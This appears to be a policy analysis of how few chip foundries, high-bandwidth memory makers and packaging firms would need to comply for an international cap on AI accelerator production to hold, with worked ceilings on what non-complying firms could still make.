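# How Few Firms Would Have to Comply to Cap the World's AI Chip Supply

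## How an AI accelerator is made and how to count the firms that matter

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest AI models run on thousands of accelerators at a time, so how fast the world's AI computing power can grow depends on how many accelerators factories make each year. A production cap would limit either that number or the total computing power of the new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, two of which include a cap on chip production.

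Limiting chip supply at the factory is attractive because very few companies can do some of the work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and full statement of this idea. It argues that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data, algorithms or talent, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, owners can stop others from using their chips, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and a few suppliers dominate several steps of production. It also argues that this concentration strengthens the other properties, but warns that it could change. Its market figures are now out of date, but Koopmanschap and Barten still cite its argument for the same purpose.

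Planning a cap requires a more precise count than "a few suppliers", so it helps to divide production into layers, each a necessary step or input. A chokepoint firm supplies so much of one layer that output falls sharply without it. A holdout is a firm with relevant capacity that does not comply with the cap, and coverage is the share of a layer's world capacity that complying firms hold. Counting the firms that matter means working out how many accelerators the holdouts could still make.

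### From design to server

Production starts with a design. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits using specialised software called design tools, and Nvidia then pays other companies to make the chip. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres and rely on partners for part of the work. Google works with Broadcom, and Amazon works with firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

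A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures the chip. Nvidia's foundries include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. Foundries use factories called fabs to build circuits on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it. One wafer yields dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an accelerator's calculations. Epoch AI puts the usual share of dies that pass testing at 50 to 85 per cent on the most advanced processes, and lower for bigger dies. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes another one to four weeks.

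The memory comes from a different set of factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data quickly. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The amount in each accelerator has grown from 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 to 288 on its B300.

Advanced packaging joins the two. In TSMC's main version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic dies and HBM stacks sit on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring that links them. Packaging cannot begin until the memory is available. Mistakes are expensive because a failed package wastes a good logic die and good memory. For the mature form of CoWoS, Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of packages succeed.

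Contractors then test the packages, mount them on boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia uses Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, among others. From this point the supply chain involves many more components, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes it as much harder to trace, with suppliers in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The stages before server assembly are therefore a better place to look for a short list of firms.

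Epoch AI dates the logic die to roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging to roughly 8. Its detailed methodology uses 10 weeks for logic, counting from when the wafer is complete. HBM must arrive before packaging, so it is also at least 8 weeks old at shipment. A cap would therefore reduce shipments only after a delay, which depends on the production stage it restricts. If packagers stopped taking new work, shipments would end in about two months. If fabs only stopped starting new logic wafers, shipments could continue for about four months. Orders can take longer than this to fill, and Nvidia has at times faced lead times of more than 12 months.

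### How much could escape a cap

None of these inputs can replace another. A firm with a million logic dies but enough memory for only a hundred thousand accelerators can finish only a hundred thousand. The scarcest input sets the total, and extra capacity in the others sits idle. Nvidia tells its investors that missing components have already held up sales of some products. Broadcom has named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its supply, and shortages of such parts can hold back finished chips even when the silicon is ready, as EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* noted on 4 December 2026.

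Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. More wafers alone would therefore have added few accelerators, if any. The bottleneck also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that packaging capacity was almost fully used in the winter of 2024–25 and then became less tight as TSMC expanded, while the four designers' share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent at the end of 2025. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of both its most advanced logic capacity and packaging.

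Now suppose that some firms refuse to join a cap. Write Hᵢ for the capacity that holdouts have in layer i over a year, and aᵢ for the amount of that layer that one finished accelerator uses up, spoiled units included. To make N accelerators the holdouts need aᵢ × N of every layer, and they have only Hᵢ. So, provided complying firms refuse to supply them,

N ≤ min(H₁/a₁, H₂/a₂, …, Hₙ/aₙ).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the holdouts could supply enough wafers for 8 million accelerators a year, enough HBM for 2 million and enough packaging for 1.5 million. At most 1.5 million accelerators would escape the cap, because packaging would run out first. Counting wafers alone would overstate the problem, since more than four-fifths of that wafer capacity couldn't be turned into finished accelerators.

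The packaging figure might come from holdouts that can process 100,000 packaging wafers a year, with 20 packages on each wafer and 75 per cent of the packages surviving. That gives 15 good packages a wafer, or 1.5 million a year. If better workmanship raised the survival rate to 90 per cent, the same production lines would turn out 1.8 million.

High coverage of one layer is enough. If complying firms held all the world's packaging capacity, uncontrolled output would be zero however many wafers and memory stacks the holdouts owned. Covering a second layer lowers the ceiling on uncontrolled output only if the holdouts' capacity in that layer would make fewer accelerators than their capacity in the first. If complying firms held 90 per cent of memory and 90 per cent of packaging, and the two layers were of similar size, the holdouts could combine their tenth of each to make about a tenth of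 total output, rather than the hundredth obtained by multiplying the two shares.

Covering a second layer is worthwhile as insurance against holdouts expanding their capacity in the first. If the holdouts in the example tripled their packaging capacity to 4.5 million, uncontrolled output would rise from 1.5 million to only 2 million, because memory would run short. If memory were not covered, output could reach 4.5 million.

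A high coverage percentage can overstate control over AI chips when the layer also serves other products. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced logic capacity at about 90 per cent, but the four big designers needed only about 12 per cent of all such capacity in 2025. By wafer count, the 10 per cent outside TSMC could cover some five-sixths of what they used if its owners gave up every other product and matched TSMC's yields. Both conditions would be hard to meet. A 90 per cent share of packaging would constrain AI chip supply far more, because AI chips use nearly all of that capacity.

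The formula also gives a worst case, because it treats the holdouts as a single enterprise. If one holdout has packaging but no memory and another has memory but no packaging, neither can make accelerators alone, but together they can reach the ceiling. Whether they would trade is a political question, and a planner who does not know the answer should assume they would.

### When the ceiling fails

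For the ceiling to hold, complying firms must refuse to sell holdouts components as well as finished accelerators. A memory maker that keeps to its own quota but sells HBM stacks to a holdout in effect adds to the holdout's capacity, as does a foundry that sells it bare dies. The holdouts must also have no substitute for the scarce input, no new capacity and no stockpile.

Substitution can be as simple as using less memory in each accelerator, with no new invention. The memory in one million B300s, measured in gigabytes, would equip 3.6 million accelerators with the H100's smaller allotment. Each would be a weaker chip, so the ceiling on total computing power would rise less than the ceiling on the number of accelerators. This is a reason to write a cap in computing power.

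Adding new capacity takes longer, but perhaps not very long. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave lead times of eight months for packaging equipment. Installation takes additional time, and Nvidia warns that qualifying a new foundry or subcontractor also delays production. A ceiling calculated from today's packaging lines is probably sound for some months, but a ceiling for several years ahead depends on predicting what the firms that don't comply will build.

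Stockpiles have already mattered. US controls on HBM exports to China took effect at the end of December 2024, and Epoch AI cites an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung shipped around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four stacks, so those shipments could have supplied memory for about 1.75 million of them, before losses in packaging. If the holdouts start with a stock Sᵢ of each input i, the ceiling for the first year becomes the smallest value of (Hᵢ + Sᵢ)/aᵢ. Stockpiling is less of a problem for a cap on packaging, because a buyer can store memory stacks or bare dies but can store packaging work only as packaged chips, which are far easier to recognise as accelerators.

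### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in per cent. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a single supplier gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is about 2.6 for the three firms above.

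Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured several layers of the chip supply chain on this scale. The figures cover 2025 markets, using data as of July 2026. The last column is calculated from the index by division.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
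| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so all four rows qualify. The figures are, if anything, slightly low, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that the data lump together. The packaging figure, for example, is 90 squared, or 8,100. If one company held the remaining 10%, the index would be 8,200.

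The index is at best a rough guide for a production cap, because what matters is the share of supply made by firms that don't comply, and the index obscures that share. Memory, for example, has 2.4 equivalent firms. Three companies make HBM, and if only the largest complied, about 43 per cent of supply would remain outside the cap.

The index also does not measure spare capacity, since it uses market shares. A supplier with 5 per cent of the market and idle production lines could double its output quickly, while another with the same share may already be running at full capacity. The index does not measure how quickly new firms can enter, either. Packaging and EUV lithography are close together in the table, but EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, as Sastry and colleagues point out, whereas a would-be packager can order equipment and receive it within the year. Akimitsu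 similarly cautions that a high share need not bring market power where entry is easy, and notes that several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates rather than audited counts.

Making an accelerator uses up part of a wafer, some HBM and a slot on a packaging line, but two of the rows, lithography machines and design software, are tools that can be reused. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, a holdout that already owned some could keep printing wafers with them. ASML's position therefore matters mainly for the condition that holdouts add no new capacity, and much less for what they can make this year.

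### Firms, factories and governments

Claims that "only a handful" of actors control the chip supply often switch between counting firms, factories and governments. Negotiators need to know the number of firms because each firm's management must decide whether to comply with a cap. Inspectors care more about the number of factories, because a single firm may run many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20, which is several times the number of companies that own them. The number of governments matters because only a government can compel an unwilling firm to comply or forbid a willing one from doing so.

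Adding up the firms in each layer overstates the total, because some firms work in more than one layer. TSMC, for example, appears under both logic and packaging. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) observes that Samsung makes both advanced logic and memory on a large scale. If Samsung refused to comply, there would be a gap in both layers.

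The three HBM makers have two home governments: South Korea's for SK Hynix and Samsung, and the United States' for Micron. If South Korea refused to take part, both of its firms could fail to comply, so the three firms' compliance should not be treated as independent. A single firm can also answer to several governments. Nvidia says that its supply chain, now mostly in Asia, is expanding into the United States and Latin America. When an existing supplier opens a plant in a new country, the number of firms stays the same, but there is another site to inspect and another government with a say in the cap.

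Measured concentration can change greatly depending on whether we count firms or countries. For the developers of leading AI models, Akimitsu finds an HHI of around 490 by firm in 2025, which indicates a fragmented market, but about 5,500 by country in 2026. The chip data include no firm-level index for leading-edge logic, only a 92 per cent share for Taiwan. That share is by territory, so it doesn't directly show how many companies would have to comply.

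The holdouts may also be concentrated in one country rather than scattered across several. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that monitoring chip production is quite feasible, but they single out China's emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat. Firms under one determined government are the most likely to pool their wafers, memory and packaging, as the worst-case ceiling assumes. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that the world could halt production of new AI chips, because so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers exist. They assess only technical feasibility and explicitly set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that a government could raise.

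## Logic foundries: TSMC and the capacity outside it

TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all the accelerators that the four largest designers sell or use. Each generation of foundry technology is called a node and named by a length in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits, although the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. Epoch AI's count of advanced wafers covers the 3- to 5-nanometre nodes because current frontier accelerators use them. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, both in the 5-nanometre class, and Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 are also 5-nanometre chips. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use 3-nanometre wafers, and Nvidia's Rubin generation is moving to that node.

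If a cap covered only logic foundries, firms that didn't comply could buy memory and packaging freely, so their supply of advanced wafers would limit how many AI chips could be made outside the cap.

### The other firms

TSMC's share of foundry revenue is smaller than its 90 per cent share of advanced production. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put it at 72.5 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC at 5.4 per cent. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* put TSMC at 73 per cent in the first quarter. These shares cover all foundry sales, including display drivers and power-management chips, so they are a poor guide to who could make accelerators. SMIC nearly matches Samsung in revenue, but TrendForce attributes SMIC's growth mainly to consumer electronics and supporting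 chips for servers.

Revenue shares also leave out Intel, which is not among TrendForce's ten largest foundries because most of its wafers become its own processors. A production cap would still have to count Intel, since a factory that makes laptop processors could make accelerators instead.

Samsung and Intel both now have processes they describe as 2-nanometre class. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that each had a chip on the market in the first quarter of 2026, Samsung's Exynos 2600 and Intel's Panther Lake, while the first device using TSMC's version was not due until the third quarter. But an early launch is weak evidence of large capacity, and neither chip is an accelerator. Samsung also makes the logic dies for its own HBM4 memory and has won some 2-nanometre work from Tesla, according to Lapedus in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. Intel was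 hoping for orders from Apple and Nvidia.

Two newcomers may join them. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with government backing, has been aiming for volume production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Terafab is Elon Musk's project to build a large chip factory. TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity and insisted on running any shared factory, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call. On those terms, Terafab would add a site for inspectors to visit but no new firm to persuade. If the talks fail and Terafab succeeds alone, it would be another firm that could refuse to comply.

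### Twenty fabs or three

Published counts of the relevant chip factories differ by nearly a factor of ten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 fabs for AI chips. The notes to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* say that two or three fabs probably support TSMC's 5-nanometre node, on which it makes most AI chips. An older paper, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), counted fewer than two dozen fabs able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below.

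The counts differ mostly because the treaty notes cover one node at one company, while Shavit's cut-off includes several older generations and every manufacturer. TSMC's own sites for the 5-nanometre class and newer are as follows.

| Site | Node | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18) | 5 and 3 nm | In production |
| Tainan, two new fabs | 3 nm | Due in the first halves of 2027 and 2028 |
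| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | In production, output rising |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In production |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Due in 2028 |

This gives two sites for the 5-nanometre class, Tainan and Arizona, which fits the treaty notes. Four sites make all of TSMC's 5-nanometre-class and newer wafers today. Samsung has advanced lines in South Korea and a new plant in Texas, and Intel has them in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland, so the total outside China is roughly ten sites. That is compatible with "fewer than 20", especially as one site can contain several factories. TSMC builds its large fabs in phases, each about the size of a separate plant, and several phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung are increasing 2-nanometre output at once. An inspectorate would need to decide early whether to count sites, phases or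 production lines.

An agreement to cap chip supply should probably list sites, because the nodes produced at each site change. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC was converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre wafers and shifting work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. An agreement that named only the 5-nanometre plants would miss a growing part of accelerator production within a year or two.

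TSMC is also adding sites. 张 reports that it plans 13 advanced-process and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six more abroad. In July it added $100 billion to its Arizona programme, enough for perhaps four or more further plants, and by October it was assessing sites in Texas. Some of these plants will do packaging, but TSMC alone could eventually have about as many relevant factories as Scher and Thiergart counted for the whole world.

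Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today, so inspectors would know where to go. Once inside, they would have a harder time telling accelerator wafers from the rest, since most advanced wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. According to the draft treaty's notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, accelerators are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But the memory is added only at packaging, so inspectors at the fab would have to rely on the size and layout of the dies, which would require seeing designs that customers keep secret.

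### What the other tenth could make

Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. This includes wafers for 2025's accelerators and for all other chips made on the same nodes. The four designers used 12 per cent of the total, or 380,000 to 420,000 wafers, while manufacturers other than TSMC produced 10 per cent, or 320,000 to 350,000. Those manufacturers could replace 83 per cent of the wafers the designers used if they redirected their entire output and matched TSMC's yields.

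This result depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure, which Epoch AI assumes. Epoch estimates TSMC's output by dividing its revenue at each node by estimated wafer prices, then uses TSMC's market share to scale that up to a world total. The method does not count Samsung's or Intel's wafers directly. If TSMC's true share were 85 per cent, its rivals would have about a third more wafers than the four designers used; at 95 per cent, they would have 40 per cent as many as the designers used. If the figure reflects only sales to outside customers, it leaves out the wafers Intel makes for itself, and the true capacity outside TSMC is larger than estimated.

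A planner can adjust the calculation for practical obstacles. Let h be the share of advanced wafers outside TSMC and a the share that accelerators use. Let r be the fraction of outside wafers that their owners redirect, and y the number of good dies they get from a wafer relative to TSMC. The holdouts' output, as a share of what the designers now make, is then

E = (h/a) × r × y.

With r and y both equal to 1, this gives the 83 per cent above.

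Yield is probably the largest obstacle. Nenni, founder of the industry forum SemiWiki, posted TrendForce figures showing that Samsung's foundry revenue fell 3.9 per cent in 2025, after low yields on its 3-nanometre process drove customers away. Lapedus called Samsung's and Intel's 2-nanometre yields questionable, and in 2026 Counterpoint Research still described raising its 2-nanometre yield as the main goal of Samsung's foundry.

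Defects lower the yield of accelerators more than that of phone chips because accelerator dies are much bigger. In the simplest standard model, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If one foundry has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and its rival has 0.2, their yields for a phone die of 1 square centimetre are 90 and 82 per cent, close enough that a customer might accept either. For an accelerator die of 8 square centimetres, the yields are 45 and 20 per cent, so the rival gets fewer than half as many good accelerators from each wafer, and y is about 0.45. Real designs do better because engineers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. A holdout could also use smaller dies, though that would take more packaging work. But a foundry's success with phone processors is not enough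 to show that it could make accelerators at a similar rate.

If the holdouts redirected half their wafers and had a relative yield of 0.45, E would be about 19 per cent. The half is an invented figure, but the example shows how much ordinary difficulties can reduce the five-sixths.

Moving a chip to another foundry also takes time, because foundries have different design rules and engineers must lay out the chip again for the new process and then test it. Asked in July about customers moving to Samsung or Intel, Wei said that a customer has to learn the technology, run test chips, prepare capacity and then raise output. TSMC put the whole process at about five years.

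That is too pessimistic an estimate for holdouts. Wei was defending his company against competitors, and his five years include time to prepare new capacity, while this calculation covers only existing fabs. A chip already designed for Samsung's process could also go into larger production at once, without a new layout. Moving designs from TSMC would still be unlikely to add much supply in the first year of a cap, but it could add a lot over three or four years.

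The claims of existing customers are easier to overcome. Samsung had a little spare capacity at the end of 2025, when its foundry reported slightly lower use of its fabs, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) argues that accelerator designers could take a larger share of logic wafers by outbidding other customers. They can afford to because logic is a modest part of their component costs. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on components, so even a doubling of wafer prices would have raised the total by less than a third. A cap on TSMC would make accelerators scarcer and more valuable, giving designers more reason to bid. A government that wanted accelerators could also order its foundry to make them.

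### Changes in 2026

Accelerators take a larger share of advanced wafers now than they did in 2025. Epoch AI expected logic supply to tighten as new designs moved to 3 nanometres. In a sign of this, TSMC named its own wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI on its January call, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By the second quarter, customers had booked all of TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre capacity, which TrendForce attributed to strong demand for AI server chips.

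The 3-nanometre node brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, up from 30 per cent in the second, while the 5-nanometre node's share fell from 33 to 28 per cent. High-performance computing rose from 66 to 68 per cent of total revenue, but that category includes ordinary server processors and networking chips, so it doesn't measure accelerators alone.

In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year for five years, and in July Wei said the true rate was higher. Capacity grows far more slowly. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reported that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by 5 to 10 per cent a year, though the company intends to put most of its new capacity into advanced nodes. As a rough estimate, if accelerators' use of wafers grows by 55 per cent a year and advanced capacity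 by 20 per cent, accelerators' share of advanced capacity rises from 12 per cent in 2025 to between 15 and 16 per cent in 2026 and about 20 per cent in 2027. If a tenth of capacity stays outside TSMC, the most production that could theoretically be redirected there falls from 83 per cent of the designers' use to about 65 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027. Part of the revenue growth comes from higher prices, so the real shift may be slower.

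These percentages fall because TSMC's accelerator output is growing, and the holdouts would still have at least as many wafers as before. If an agreement held world output at its 2025 level, the relevant figure would still be 83 per cent, and it would rise as Samsung and Intel expanded. Under a total ban on new accelerators, the number of uncontrolled wafers would be the same however many accelerators TSMC had made before the ban.

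The move to 3 nanometres makes the newest designs harder to copy outside TSMC, given Samsung's poor record at that node. But a holdout would not need the newest design. Blackwell belongs to the 5-nanometre class, where Samsung has more experience. Counterpoint Research names demand for Samsung's 4- and 5-nanometre processes as one of the main causes of Samsung's revenue growth in 2026.

### The number of foundries needed

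TSMC's compliance alone would be enough for a short cap that could tolerate some leakage. In the first year, low yields and the need to redesign chips for other foundries would probably keep uncontrolled output well below a fifth of current production. After that, the estimate becomes steadily less reliable, because customers TSMC had turned away would depend on Samsung and Intel and have a strong incentive to help them improve their yields.

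A logic cap meant to last several years therefore has to cover three foundries outside China: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Adding Samsung is more urgent than adding Intel because Samsung already sells advanced wafers to other companies, whereas Intel would have to displace its own processors or win new customers. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could compel all three firms to comply. If Rapidus reached volume production, the cap would have to cover it too, and Japan's government would need to join.

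This group would not include SMIC or cover any advanced dies that Huawei obtained from foreign foundries. Capping all of the world's logic production would also require SMIC, which brings the total to four firms today, and would need China's consent.

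## High-bandwidth memory: three makers

HBM starts as dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers. The memory maker thins each DRAM die to 30 or 40 thousandths of a millimetre and runs vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, through the silicon. It then stacks 8 to 16 of these dies on a base die, which controls the stack and links it to the accelerator. HBM4, the generation that went into production this year, takes more than six months from wafer to finished stack, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Tapped as NVIDIA Rubin HBM4 Suppliers* (2026). Packaging to shipment takes another eight weeks, so a cap that stopped only new memory wafers would take about eight months to reduce shipments.

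Stacking is hard because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98 per cent chance of surviving, 78 per cent of the stacks work. If each has a 95 per cent chance, only 54 per cent do. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from about 60 to nearly 80 per cent in six months, according to TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026). If stacking caused all the losses, the survival rate per layer rose from roughly 96 to 98 per cent.

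Experienced memory companies have struggled with this too. In 2024 TrendForce expected Micron to make only about 20,000 HBM wafers a month, half of earlier forecasts, while Samsung made 130,000. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributed the shortfall mainly to Micron's inexperience with the vertical connections. A newcomer would also have to learn to make good DRAM first, and few companies still make it. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) recounts how price crashes cut the number of significant DRAM suppliers from about 20 in the mid-1990s to three or four today.

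### Shares in 2026

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each firm's share of HBM revenue. The last two rows are calculated from the shares.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 22% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| HHI | 4,174 | 4,246 | 3,913 |
| Equivalent number of equal firms | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

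The index of 4,174 that Akimitsu reports for 2025 equals the sum of the squared fourth-quarter shares (57² + 22² + 21²). The index has hardly changed since, but the firms may have changed order. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Samsung said in October that its HBM share appeared to have caught up with its share of all DRAM, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"* (권, 2026). Counterpoint put that DRAM share at 38 per cent.

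These figures are not very consistent. If $8.7 billion was 38 per cent of the market, Micron must have had about 29 per cent, well above its share in any quarter in the table. Samsung's lead is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix all make HBM4. Samsung began shipping it in February, and by the third quarter HBM4 brought in 60 per cent of the company's HBM revenue. Micron began shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in March, according to Otto's *Micron* (2026). SK Hynix, the leader in the previous generation, had trouble with the timing of data signals, and its volume production slipped to the third quarter.

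Nvidia probably needs more than one of the three makers. It now ships over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. With 72 GPUs per rack and eight HBM4 stacks per GPU, 1,000 racks would use 576,000 stacks (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). TrendForce (2026) predicted in February that no single supplier could meet the demand for Rubin.

### What one refusal would cost

A foundry that refused to join a cap would have to take wafers away from phone and PC chips and win over designers who now use TSMC. A memory maker that refused would only have to keep selling its stacks, which already go into accelerators and which its customers have already tested.

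Applying the formula for logic, E = (h/a) × r × y, to memory shows the difference. For a memory holdout with a fifth of supply, h is 0.2. The four largest designers bought over 90 per cent of HBM by value in 2025, so a is about 0.9. The holdout does not need to redirect production or improve its yield, so r and y are both close to 1. E is therefore about 22 per cent of the designers' output, available from the first day. A fifth of the monthly stacks would equip 14,400 Vera Rubin GPUs.

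Based on second-quarter shares, 18 per cent of HBM supply would fall outside the cap if Micron refused to comply, 33 per cent if Samsung did and 50 per cent if SK Hynix did. These shares describe only the starting position, and they measure revenue, so a firm that sells more expensive memory has a smaller share of gigabytes than its figure here.

### Converting ordinary memory lines

A holdout could convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and Samsung has the most room to do so. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 200K 1c DRAM Wafers/Month by 2026* (2025) put Samsung's total DRAM output at 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, of which HBM now takes about 150,000. That leaves about 525,000 wafers a month for other DRAM.

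Micron's recent growth suggests how quickly a maker can add HBM capacity. Micron could process 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025, and industry sources expect about 100,000 by the end of 2026. According to TrendForce's *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers*, Micron is short of clean-room space until its new American fab opens, so much of the increase probably comes from existing DRAM lines. A determined maker that refused to comply with a cap could plausibly add 60,000 wafers a month within a year.

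The table applies that rate to each company. It uses 175,000 wafers for SK Hynix, the midpoint of the industry range of 150,000 to 200,000, which makes the world total about 425,000. The percentages are shares of that total.

| Firm refusing | HBM wafers a month, end of 2026 | Outside the cap at the start | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 100,000 | 24% | 38% |
| Samsung | 150,000 | 35% | 49% |
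| SK Hynix | 175,000 | 41% | 55% |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | 325,000 | 76% | 105% |

If South Korea stayed out, its two firms could replace all of today's supply in about a year by expanding. Micron starts higher here than in the revenue figures mainly because the table includes its growth in the second half of 2026.

Samsung might go faster. It planned to equip lines for another 140,000 wafers a month of its newest DRAM during 2026, partly by converting old ones. If it could convert lines to HBM at that rate, it would reach 68 per cent of current world capacity after one year and all of it after two. But HBM also needs machines for thinning, connecting and stacking the chips. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) named yield and customer approval as the short-term limits on supply, and called expansion of these later steps critical. Production also takes six months, so a line converted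 in January would deliver nothing before July.

Commercial plans are slower than any of this. SK Hynix used about 30 per cent of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2025 and was on course to use nearly 40 per cent by 2027, according to a Korean report that TrendForce relayed. With total capacity of about 500,000 wafers a month, that would add about 50,000 wafers a month for HBM over two years.

Converting DRAM capacity to HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory by roughly three gigabytes for every gigabyte of HBM produced. Micron says HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that HBM will take 22 per cent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but provide only 9 per cent of the bits, which implies a ratio of about 2.9. Converting 60,000 wafers a month would reduce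 Samsung's ordinary DRAM output by about 11 per cent and the world's by about 4 per cent. To replace all of today's HBM by itself, Samsung would have to give up a little over half of its ordinary output.

Since early 2026, a wafer of server DRAM has earned more than a wafer of HBM, and TrendForce expects makers to move capacity between the two as prices change. SK Hynix switched some HBM lines to ordinary DRAM this year after its HBM4 was delayed.

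A cap would weaken this restraint. HBM would become scarce and its price would rise, while the complying firms could turn their idle HBM lines back to ordinary DRAM. Suppose Samsung refused to comply and the other two stopped making HBM altogether. Those two would free about 275,000 wafers a month, the same amount Samsung would need to convert to replace their HBM. The firms would in effect swap customers, and the world would lose hardly any ordinary memory.

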